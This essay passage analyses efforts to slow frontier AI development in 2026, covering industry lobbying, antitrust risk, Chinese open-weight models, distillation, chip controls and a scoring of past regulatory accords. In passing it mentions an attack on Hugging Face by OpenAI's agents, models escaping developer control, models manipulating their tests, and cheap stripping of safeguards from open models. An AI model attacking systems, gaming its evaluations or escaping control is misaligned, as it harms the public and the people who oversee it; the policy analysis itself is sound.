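Some of the companies facing these laws want stricter ones. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals to limit how fast their own industry advances. DuPont also asked for limits on CFCs, but CFCs were a small part of its business. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company has a substitute to sell if it has to stop improving them.

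### What a delay costs

Anthropic went public on 19 November, the first major AI developer to do so, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record set in June by SpaceX, xAI's owner (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

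Much of that price reflects expected growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic had been profitable for only two consecutive quarters when it was preparing to list, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If a delayed model release cut the share price by a tenth, shareholders would lose $175 billion, far more than any fine in the laws passed so far. OpenAI has said it will not list this year while it continues its safety work.

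Developers also have bills that do not shrink when a model is late. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl agreed on a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana, partly with borrowed money on which interest is due whether or not the next model is ready.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a rare example of a company choosing to wait. It did so mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

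The profit a company loses by waiting to release a model depends on which other companies also wait. Suppose that having the best model on the market brings in an extra $1 billion a month in profit, and that the leading company expects to release its model three months before its closest rival.

| Who waits six weeks | Leader's head start | Value of the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | $3 billion |
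| The leader alone | 1.5 months | $1.5 billion |
| The follower alone | 4.5 months | $4.5 billion |
| Both | 3 months | $3 billion, six weeks later |

The leader loses half its advantage if it waits alone but very little if its rival waits too. A follower may struggle with even a joint delay, because it stays in second place and has fewer sales to cover the cost of its computers.

### Calls for a slower pace

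Employees made the first organised request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

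The statement called for the means to slow down later but not for anyone to slow down yet, so the companies could sign it without giving anything up. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed but commented that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

The executives went further on 12 September. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic had the models been more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with rivals such as China. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according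 to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports.

Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes its two strictest provisions: companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and for developers to prove their safeguards before each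 new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

None of this had produced a law by early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. Companies that expect a law have a reason to publish their preferred version early, as the chemical industry did with weapons inspections.

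### Pressure for lighter rules

The AI industry's best-documented success in 2026 was a shorter government review of new models. In May, Trump postponed an executive order that would have asked developers to give the government 90 days' early access to them. The version he signed on 2 June asked for 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight. Developers can decline the review, so the government lost no legal power through the change. But a company that took part for 90 days could have lost its whole lead over a rival that did not.

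State laws are a larger target of lobbying. A developer that sells nationwide would prefer one national law to fifty state laws, and would most prefer a weak national law that overrides the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

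Anthropic privately lobbied for its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes these terms.

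The word "imminent" might prevent the government from stopping a model that seemed likely to cause a disaster within two years but not within weeks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and attributes this to the company's business interests. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that lawmakers would treat such a draft as what Anthropic was asking for.

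Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Public criticism therefore seems to have shifted the company's position, at least in public. The private draft probably shows better than the essays what Anthropic would have settled for in October.

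Companies and their backers also spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a national framework in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are not totals for the election, but they gave opponents of state regulation a large early lead in funding.

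Brockman's two positions are compatible, since a person can oppose state laws and still want national or international limits. But if the campaign against state laws succeeds and Congress passes nothing, developers will face no binding rules in the United States.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Whether a rule would favor large developers in this way depends on its terms.

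Audits and disclosure cost small companies proportionally more. Suppose they cost every developer $20 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue, and one with $600 million would pay over 3 per cent. But legislators can exempt small companies, and New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced in July, also varies its requirements by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most makers of small custom models would be exempt from rules like these. The burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for companies just above the threshold that are growing fast enough to challenge the leaders.

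Licensing fits Sacks's accusation much better. If a company needs permission to train or release a model, an incumbent can sell its approved models while it waits, but a start-up has nothing to sell. A start-up spending $50 million a month would use up $300 million during a six-month review. OpenAI's proposal would work somewhat like a licence, although a threshold set at the most advanced capabilities would apply to the leading companies first.

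Slowing every AI company could favour either the leader or its followers. If all companies slow equally, the leader stays in front, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed this. But a wait that applies only to models more capable than any before would mostly hold back the leader. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a rule of this kind, waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. If Congress imposed a 90-day version, a follower three months behind could catch up. If the follower also had to wait once it reached the same level, the leader would keep its lead.

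Supporters of the companies reply that the leading companies would bind themselves too, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence for this. Amodei says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily check how much. Caution also has commercial benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, which other companies then copied. Securing an unreleased model's weights also protects a valuable trade secret.

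Sacks's charge is therefore strong against licensing and against a private draft that combined weak federal powers with relief from state laws, but fairly weak against audits with a size threshold and a wait that applies to the leader first. Even where the charge holds, a rule that helps incumbents can reduce risk, as the limits on CFCs did while benefiting DuPont.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

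American antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they offer customers, and a good motive alone does not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

On 18 September, six days after the executives' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their evidence includes the public exchange of 12 September and the employees' statement from July.

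The plaintiffs object to what they call an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They must therefore show that executives who praised each other's ideas in public had made an agreement, which will be difficult. The suit could still be expensive for the companies, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million.

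Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (quoted in Huamani and Chan). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that the companies could hold properly structured safety talks without one.

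Companies that share test methods or accident reports take on fairly little legal risk, since sharing need not restrict what anybody sells. Agreeing on how long to delay the next model is much riskier. The Department of Justice could promise not to challenge such an agreement, but subscribers could still sue, so full protection would probably require an act of Congress. If Congress has to act anyway, it could impose the delay itself, which would also bind developers that refused to join. Amodei reached a similar conclusion in November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

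## AI developers outside an accord

An act of Congress could bind every developer in the United States, but not Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, which build China's strongest models. These companies release many open-weight models and would be the main producers outside an accord among today's signatory companies.

Some developers outside the accord are American. Amazon did not sign the White House accord in September, and has since released an open-weight model called Ergo. Signatories publish weights too. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia, though it judges that these lag behind the Chinese ones.

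### How far behind the outsiders are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

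Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how uncertain these figures are. It scored 157.3, about four and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first American model to pass that score in March. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a plausible range of 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstates the result. The article relied on a ranking of text models in which Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model.

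The lag also varies between companies. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo 177 days behind. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

Hacking ability matters most for the dangers that recent accords address, and estimates of the lead in it differ. In a November report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead. It cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, found a lag of four to five months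 on 70 narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the best open model. A lead of roughly half a year or a little less fits all three.

Developers outside an accord may have rules of their own. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but apparently missed their deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a Chinese industry alliance's voluntary commitments on safety teams and testing. China's government also requires companies to register and test their models, under AI regulations that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the world's most extensive and detailed. These measures could make Chinese models safer, but they do not require any company to slow down.

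### Why American companies use Chinese models

The two House committees spent seven months asking why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs concluded that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's customised version of Alibaba's Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has called its use of Chinese models "limited" and says most of its AI work runs on American ones.

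Price comparisons depend heavily on the models chosen. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25. But V4 Flash is a small model and Opus 4.8 was a flagship. Kimi K3 is much closer to Opus 4.8 in ability, and it cost only 40 per cent less.

RAND (2026) found that price did not meaningfully explain differences in adoption across countries, even though Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. Chinese models had done best in developing countries and in countries close to China. The House committees' companies buy AI in bulk for routine work, so they probably care more about price than the average user does.

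A study cited by the Takshashila Institution found that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. The data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so these models' share of all AI use was presumably lower. Still, the rise shows how quickly customers can switch when a cheaper model is good enough.

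### Four channels of leakage

If an accord made signatory companies' models worse or more expensive, some customers would change supplier, as borrowers did when they went to shadow banks. A producer of physical goods outside an accord needs enough capacity to serve its new customers. An open-weight developer doesn't, because an American cloud company can run the model on American chips, and the model doesn't pass through customs. The developer may also earn nothing from the new users. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so their switch took revenue from American companies without funding China's next model. That may change because, according to the House report, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

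Work and staff can also move abroad. Factories have moved to escape environmental rules, and A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his Dutch employer back to Pakistan. A data centre is about as hard to move as a factory, but a researcher can change employer within weeks, and one in the United States could join an American company outside the accord without leaving the country. No leading developer has slowed down long enough to show how many researchers would leave.

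Developers outside an accord can use *distillation* to learn from the model of a company bound by it. They send the model a huge number of questions and train their own to produce similar answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. In July a senior White House official said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The House Select Committee on China says Anysphere reportedly built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, so some American capabilities may have returned to the United States in a cheaper product.

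Reverse engineering is only partly analogous to distillation. A rival could analyse a sample of DuPont's refrigerant but still had to work out how to make it in bulk, whereas a company distilling a model can train its own model directly on the answers it collects. Distillation also differs from ordinary leakage because it depends on the leading companies' progress. If they stop releasing better models, outsiders soon run out of new things to copy.

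Released model weights have no close physical equivalent. Old insulating foam kept releasing CFCs after the ban, but each block held a fixed amount of gas, whereas users can copy a model without limit. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The House report notes that users can rename a model, build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and strip away its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An accord reached after a model's release could not recall the model. However, a released model doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further, so it sets a minimum for the capabilities available to everyone but doesn't advance the frontier.

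### How much time a slowdown would buy

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. As an illustration, suppose that outsiders are six months behind, which is 7 points, and keep gaining 14 points a year while signatory companies halve their pace to 7. The gap then shrinks by 7 points a year and closes in one year. More generally:

time to catch up = outsiders' lag ÷ fraction by which signatories slow down

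The index's 14 points cancel out, so the result depends only on the lag and the size of the slowdown.

| Outsiders' lag | Signatories slow by a quarter | Signatories slow by half | Signatories stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The result depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, which at 14 points a year is less than 5 points, yet the average gap it measured was 8 points. If signatories halved their pace, outsiders would catch up in eight months from the smaller gap and in nearly 14 months from the larger one.

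The lag also limits how far the accord can delay the world's best model. In the six-month case, the signatories gain 14 points in two years instead of 28. The outsiders start 7 points behind and gain 28, which puts them 21 points above the signatories' starting level. The world's best model is therefore 7 points lower than it would have been without the accord, although the signatories gave up 14, so outsiders have offset half of the restraint. After five years the signatories have given up 35 points, but the best model is still only 7 points lower, so the offset is 80 per cent. Those 7 points equal a delay of six months, the same as the original lag. This is the maximum delay, and a stricter slowdown would only reach it sooner.

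The outsiders in this example never speed up, so there is no leakage by the usual definition. If they won customers and staff from the signatories and grew faster as a result, the accord would gain even less time.

The most important omitted factor is copying, which works in the accord's favour. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive argues that if Chinese developers progress largely by copying public American models, slowing those models would also slow the Chinese ones, without a treaty. Suppose that half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying. When the signatories halve their pace, that half of the outsiders' progress also slows by half, so the outsiders gain 10.5 points a year instead of 14 and need two years to catch up instead of one. If all their progress came from copying, they would never catch up.

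Nobody has measured the true share, and mtslive calls the argument speculation. Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, so the share is probably well below 100 per cent. Outsiders can copy only what companies release, so a leading company could preserve its lead over China by keeping its best models private, but if it continued to improve them, this would not slow the development that worries people.

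The calculation also assumes steady progress. If AI does an increasing share of AI research, a company with better models and more chips may widen its lead, and a six-month lag could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now.

### Chips as the good that members can withhold

The ozone treaty's members could threaten outsiders with the loss of trade, and the obvious equivalent for AI is to withhold advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would give only members access to these chips. A country would first regulate its own frontier developers. An international agency would then certify and monitor those rules, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Governments could apply the same condition to companies at home, so that a developer that refused oversight could not get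 enough chips for a large training run.

The supply of chips is concentrated enough that they could be withheld from developers outside an accord. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as working with far less computing power because of existing American export controls.

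Developers can build capable models with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5. Distillation may explain part of that efficiency. Kimi K2.5 would fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so a rule based only on computing power would not cover it. Belfield acknowledges that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for controlling chips.

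Smuggling weakens export controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. Such a wide range suggests that governments know little about the trade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, or to detect whether it is diverted through another country. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they are much weaker evidence than the air samples ozone scientists used, because power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

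Engineers could build meters into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, other suppliers may have ended the present concentration of chip supply. Huawei already makes AI chips in China. They have so far been less powerful than Nvidia's best, but withholding foreign chips from China guarantees them customers, much as limits on CFCs created a market for DuPont's substitutes.

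The United States has also not withheld chips consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A country that can buy good chips without joining an accord has less reason to join. Even a strict embargo would not stop American companies from running Chinese models they had already downloaded.

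### Restraint without trust

If the United States cannot force China into an accord, the two countries would have to agree to one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that they could do so despite their rivalry, because neither gains from an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating their tests, rather than negotiate a general limit on the pace of AI development. If a sign appeared before safeguards were ready, both would pause specified kinds of work. Verification would only have to make cheating risky and burdensome enough that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

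Supporters of this approach think ordinary inspections could achieve a lot. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in companies and data centres to examine equipment and question employees. Rivals have started with small steps before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits with helping arms control negotiations. China's government could also use its system of registering and testing models to carry out an agreement at home.

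One argument against an accord, which Wagman recognises, is that each country has a reason to slow down only if it is confident that the other has too, and a secret training run could bring a large advantage. Inspectors would need access to companies whose methods are worth stealing, and the drug industry raised the same objection to biological weapons inspections. A training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because it resembles other work in a data centre. Companies might also ignore an accord that their governments had signed. Many incorporation firms ignored the standards of the FATF, where Wagman chaired a risk group, even though their governments had committed to them.

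China may also see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it in second place. Its State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report, and its developers are operating at a loss, with state support, to win users abroad. An agreement to pause in an emergency would set China back much less than one that slowed its developers every year, so it seems more plausible.

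China could close one channel of leakage without any agreement. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, fewer powerful model weights would spread with no way to recall them, and companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, would have to keep using older versions or find another supplier.

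## Scoring the AI industry against the earlier cases

Six conditions seem to have affected how the earlier agreements turned out, including supply from outside an accord. Scoring every case on all six makes it possible to compare AI with CFCs and cigarettes. The scores are judgements, but readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate the totals.

### Six criteria

Each criterion scores 0, 1 or 2, and a higher score should make compliance easier. The highest possible total is 12.

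| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Over 300 firms must comply to cover most of the activity | 31 to 300 | 30 or fewer |
| Profit under the rule | The rule cuts the main product and firms have no substitute | Firms keep their main business but bear costs | Leading firms can earn at least as much as before |
| Detection | Outsiders depend on what firms report | Outsiders find some breaches, often late | Outsiders with access check most firms every few years |
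| Backstop | No penalty in practice | Penalties are small, patchy or untried | A breach can cost a firm its market, its licence or much of its profit |
| Little supply outside | Outsiders supply most of the market, or could replace most of the cut within two years | Outsiders could replace part of the cut | Outsiders could replace little |
| Governments do not want the output | Leading governments want more of it | Governments are divided, or want it in some cases | Hardly any government wants it |

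### How few companies lead in AI

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount running worldwide at about 16 million H100 equivalents. The last column counts the models that set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index between September 2024 and June 2026.

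| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of world total | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 1 |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 0 |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 13 |

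The world total assumes that buyers take three months to install new chips. If they take six, only about 12 million chips were running and the five developers' share was 51 per cent. Their share will probably grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent and expand a third faster than the world total, they will hold about 40 per cent in two and a half years.

The lead in capability is more concentrated than computing power is. Three companies set all 13 records. OpenAI and Anthropic have since scored higher, with GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

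Both companies rent nearly all their computers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government could therefore put pressure on a reluctant developer through the companies that rent it computers.

User ratings give a less concentrated picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six companies, two of them Chinese, whose best models scored between 1,424 and 1,503 in March 2026 when people compared pairs of answers. These ratings work like chess ratings:

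chance that users prefer the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 79 points, users would still choose the sixth company's answer about 39 per cent of the time. Six companies are few enough to score 2 for concentration, but because they compete so closely, customers can more easily leave a company that an accord slows down.

### The scores

AI appears twice because the two kinds of accord under discussion would affect companies very differently. The first would require outside audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The second would limit how capable models may become or how quickly developers may improve them.

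| Case | Few firms | Profit under the rule | Detection | Backstop | Little supply outside | Governments do not want the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | 2: 26 companies | 2: safer plants stop less often and cost less to insure | 2: inspections every two years | 2: insurer and federal regulator | 2: every US operator joined | 2: nobody wanted accidents | 12 |
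| CFCs | 2: 13 to 17 main producers | 2: dearer substitutes to sell | 1: air samples exposed illegal output years late | 2: trade ban on non-members | 2: members had 83% of consumption at the start | 2: governments wanted cooling, which substitutes could provide | 11 |
| Chemical weapons | 0: 5,502 declared plants | 2: firms no longer made weapons | 1: few plants inspected each year | 2: criminal law and a trade ban | 2: 193 parties | 2: few governments still wanted them | 9 |
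| Bank capital | 1: about 100 large banks | 1: lending continues at lower returns | 2: supervisors see the books | 2: limits on dividends and bonuses | 1: non-banks took some lending | 1: governments want credit as well as safety | 8 |
| Nuclear exports | 2: a few vendors per country | 1: reactor sales continue | 1: inspectors found Iraq's purchases years late | 1: national licences, no penalty for governments | 1: small workshops could make parts | 1: exceptions for favoured buyers | 7 |
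| Tobacco | 2: four multinationals and China's state company | 0: the rule targets the main product | 1: packets are visible, smuggling is hidden | 1: national fines, weakly enforced | 2: 183 parties | 0: China owns its producer, and treasuries want the tax | 6 |
| Responsible Care | 0: about 1,500 firms | 1: better image, costly clean-up | 1: public emissions data, self-assessed conduct | 0: nobody expelled | 0: two-thirds of plants outside | 2: nobody wanted pollution | 4 |
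| AI: audits and disclosure | 2: about six developers | 1: modest cost, same business | 1: auditors whom the companies hire | 1: large EU fines, so far untried | 1: Chinese developers, and Amazon in part | 1: some governments want secrecy | 7 |
| AI: limit on capability or pace | 2: the same developers | 0: better models are the business | 1: outsiders can test released models only | 0: no law sets a limit | 0: rivals are months behind | 0: the US and China both want the lead | 3 |

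Several scores are close calls. Tobacco could score 0 for its backstop, since *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, a review prepared for the convention's impact assessment, found weak enforcement in the vast majority of countries. It scores 1 because companies do print the warnings that national laws require.

The limit on AI scores 0 for profit because the leading companies' revenue is growing so fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, or about 17 per cent a month. After six more months at that pace, the annual rate would be about $269 billion. If a limit halved the monthly growth, the rate would be $171 billion. The gap of nearly $100 billion is an upper estimate, because growth this fast cannot last and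 does not depend only on new models. It still explains why a developer would resist slowing down alone.

A producer outside an accord can create a danger that the accord was supposed to prevent, even if it has few paying customers. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But they also describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

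Detection scores 1 for both accords. An outsider can test a released model within days, but a company can keep an unreleased one secret for months. Violations of chip controls can also go undetected at first. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, but such data can reveal a shipment only after it has crossed the border.

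*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Even the audit accord therefore scores only 1 on the last criterion.

### Which criteria tracked the outcomes

The same scale applies to the three outcomes. For adherence, a 2 means that those responsible for most of the activity joined and adopted the main rules. For compliance, it means that most firms did most of what the rules required. For effect, it means there is good evidence of a large improvement. A 1 means partial or uncertain success, and a 0 means little or none.

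| Case | Criteria total | Formal adherence | Firm compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CFCs | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bank capital | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear exports | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tobacco | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsible Care | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tobacco treaty gets only 1 for adherence because nearly every country joined but few adopted its main policies in full. The nuclear operators' institute gets 1 for effect because every American operator joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with. Responsible Care's 0 is based on its pollution record, and its record on accidents may be better.

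Firms mostly complied in four cases and partly complied in three. The gap between the two groups' average scores on each criterion is a rough measure of how well that criterion tracked compliance. The last column gives the smallest and largest gaps that result from dropping any one case.

| Criterion | Average where firms mostly complied | Average where they partly complied | Gap | Gap with one case dropped |
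|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| Profit under the rule | 1.75 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Little supply outside | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
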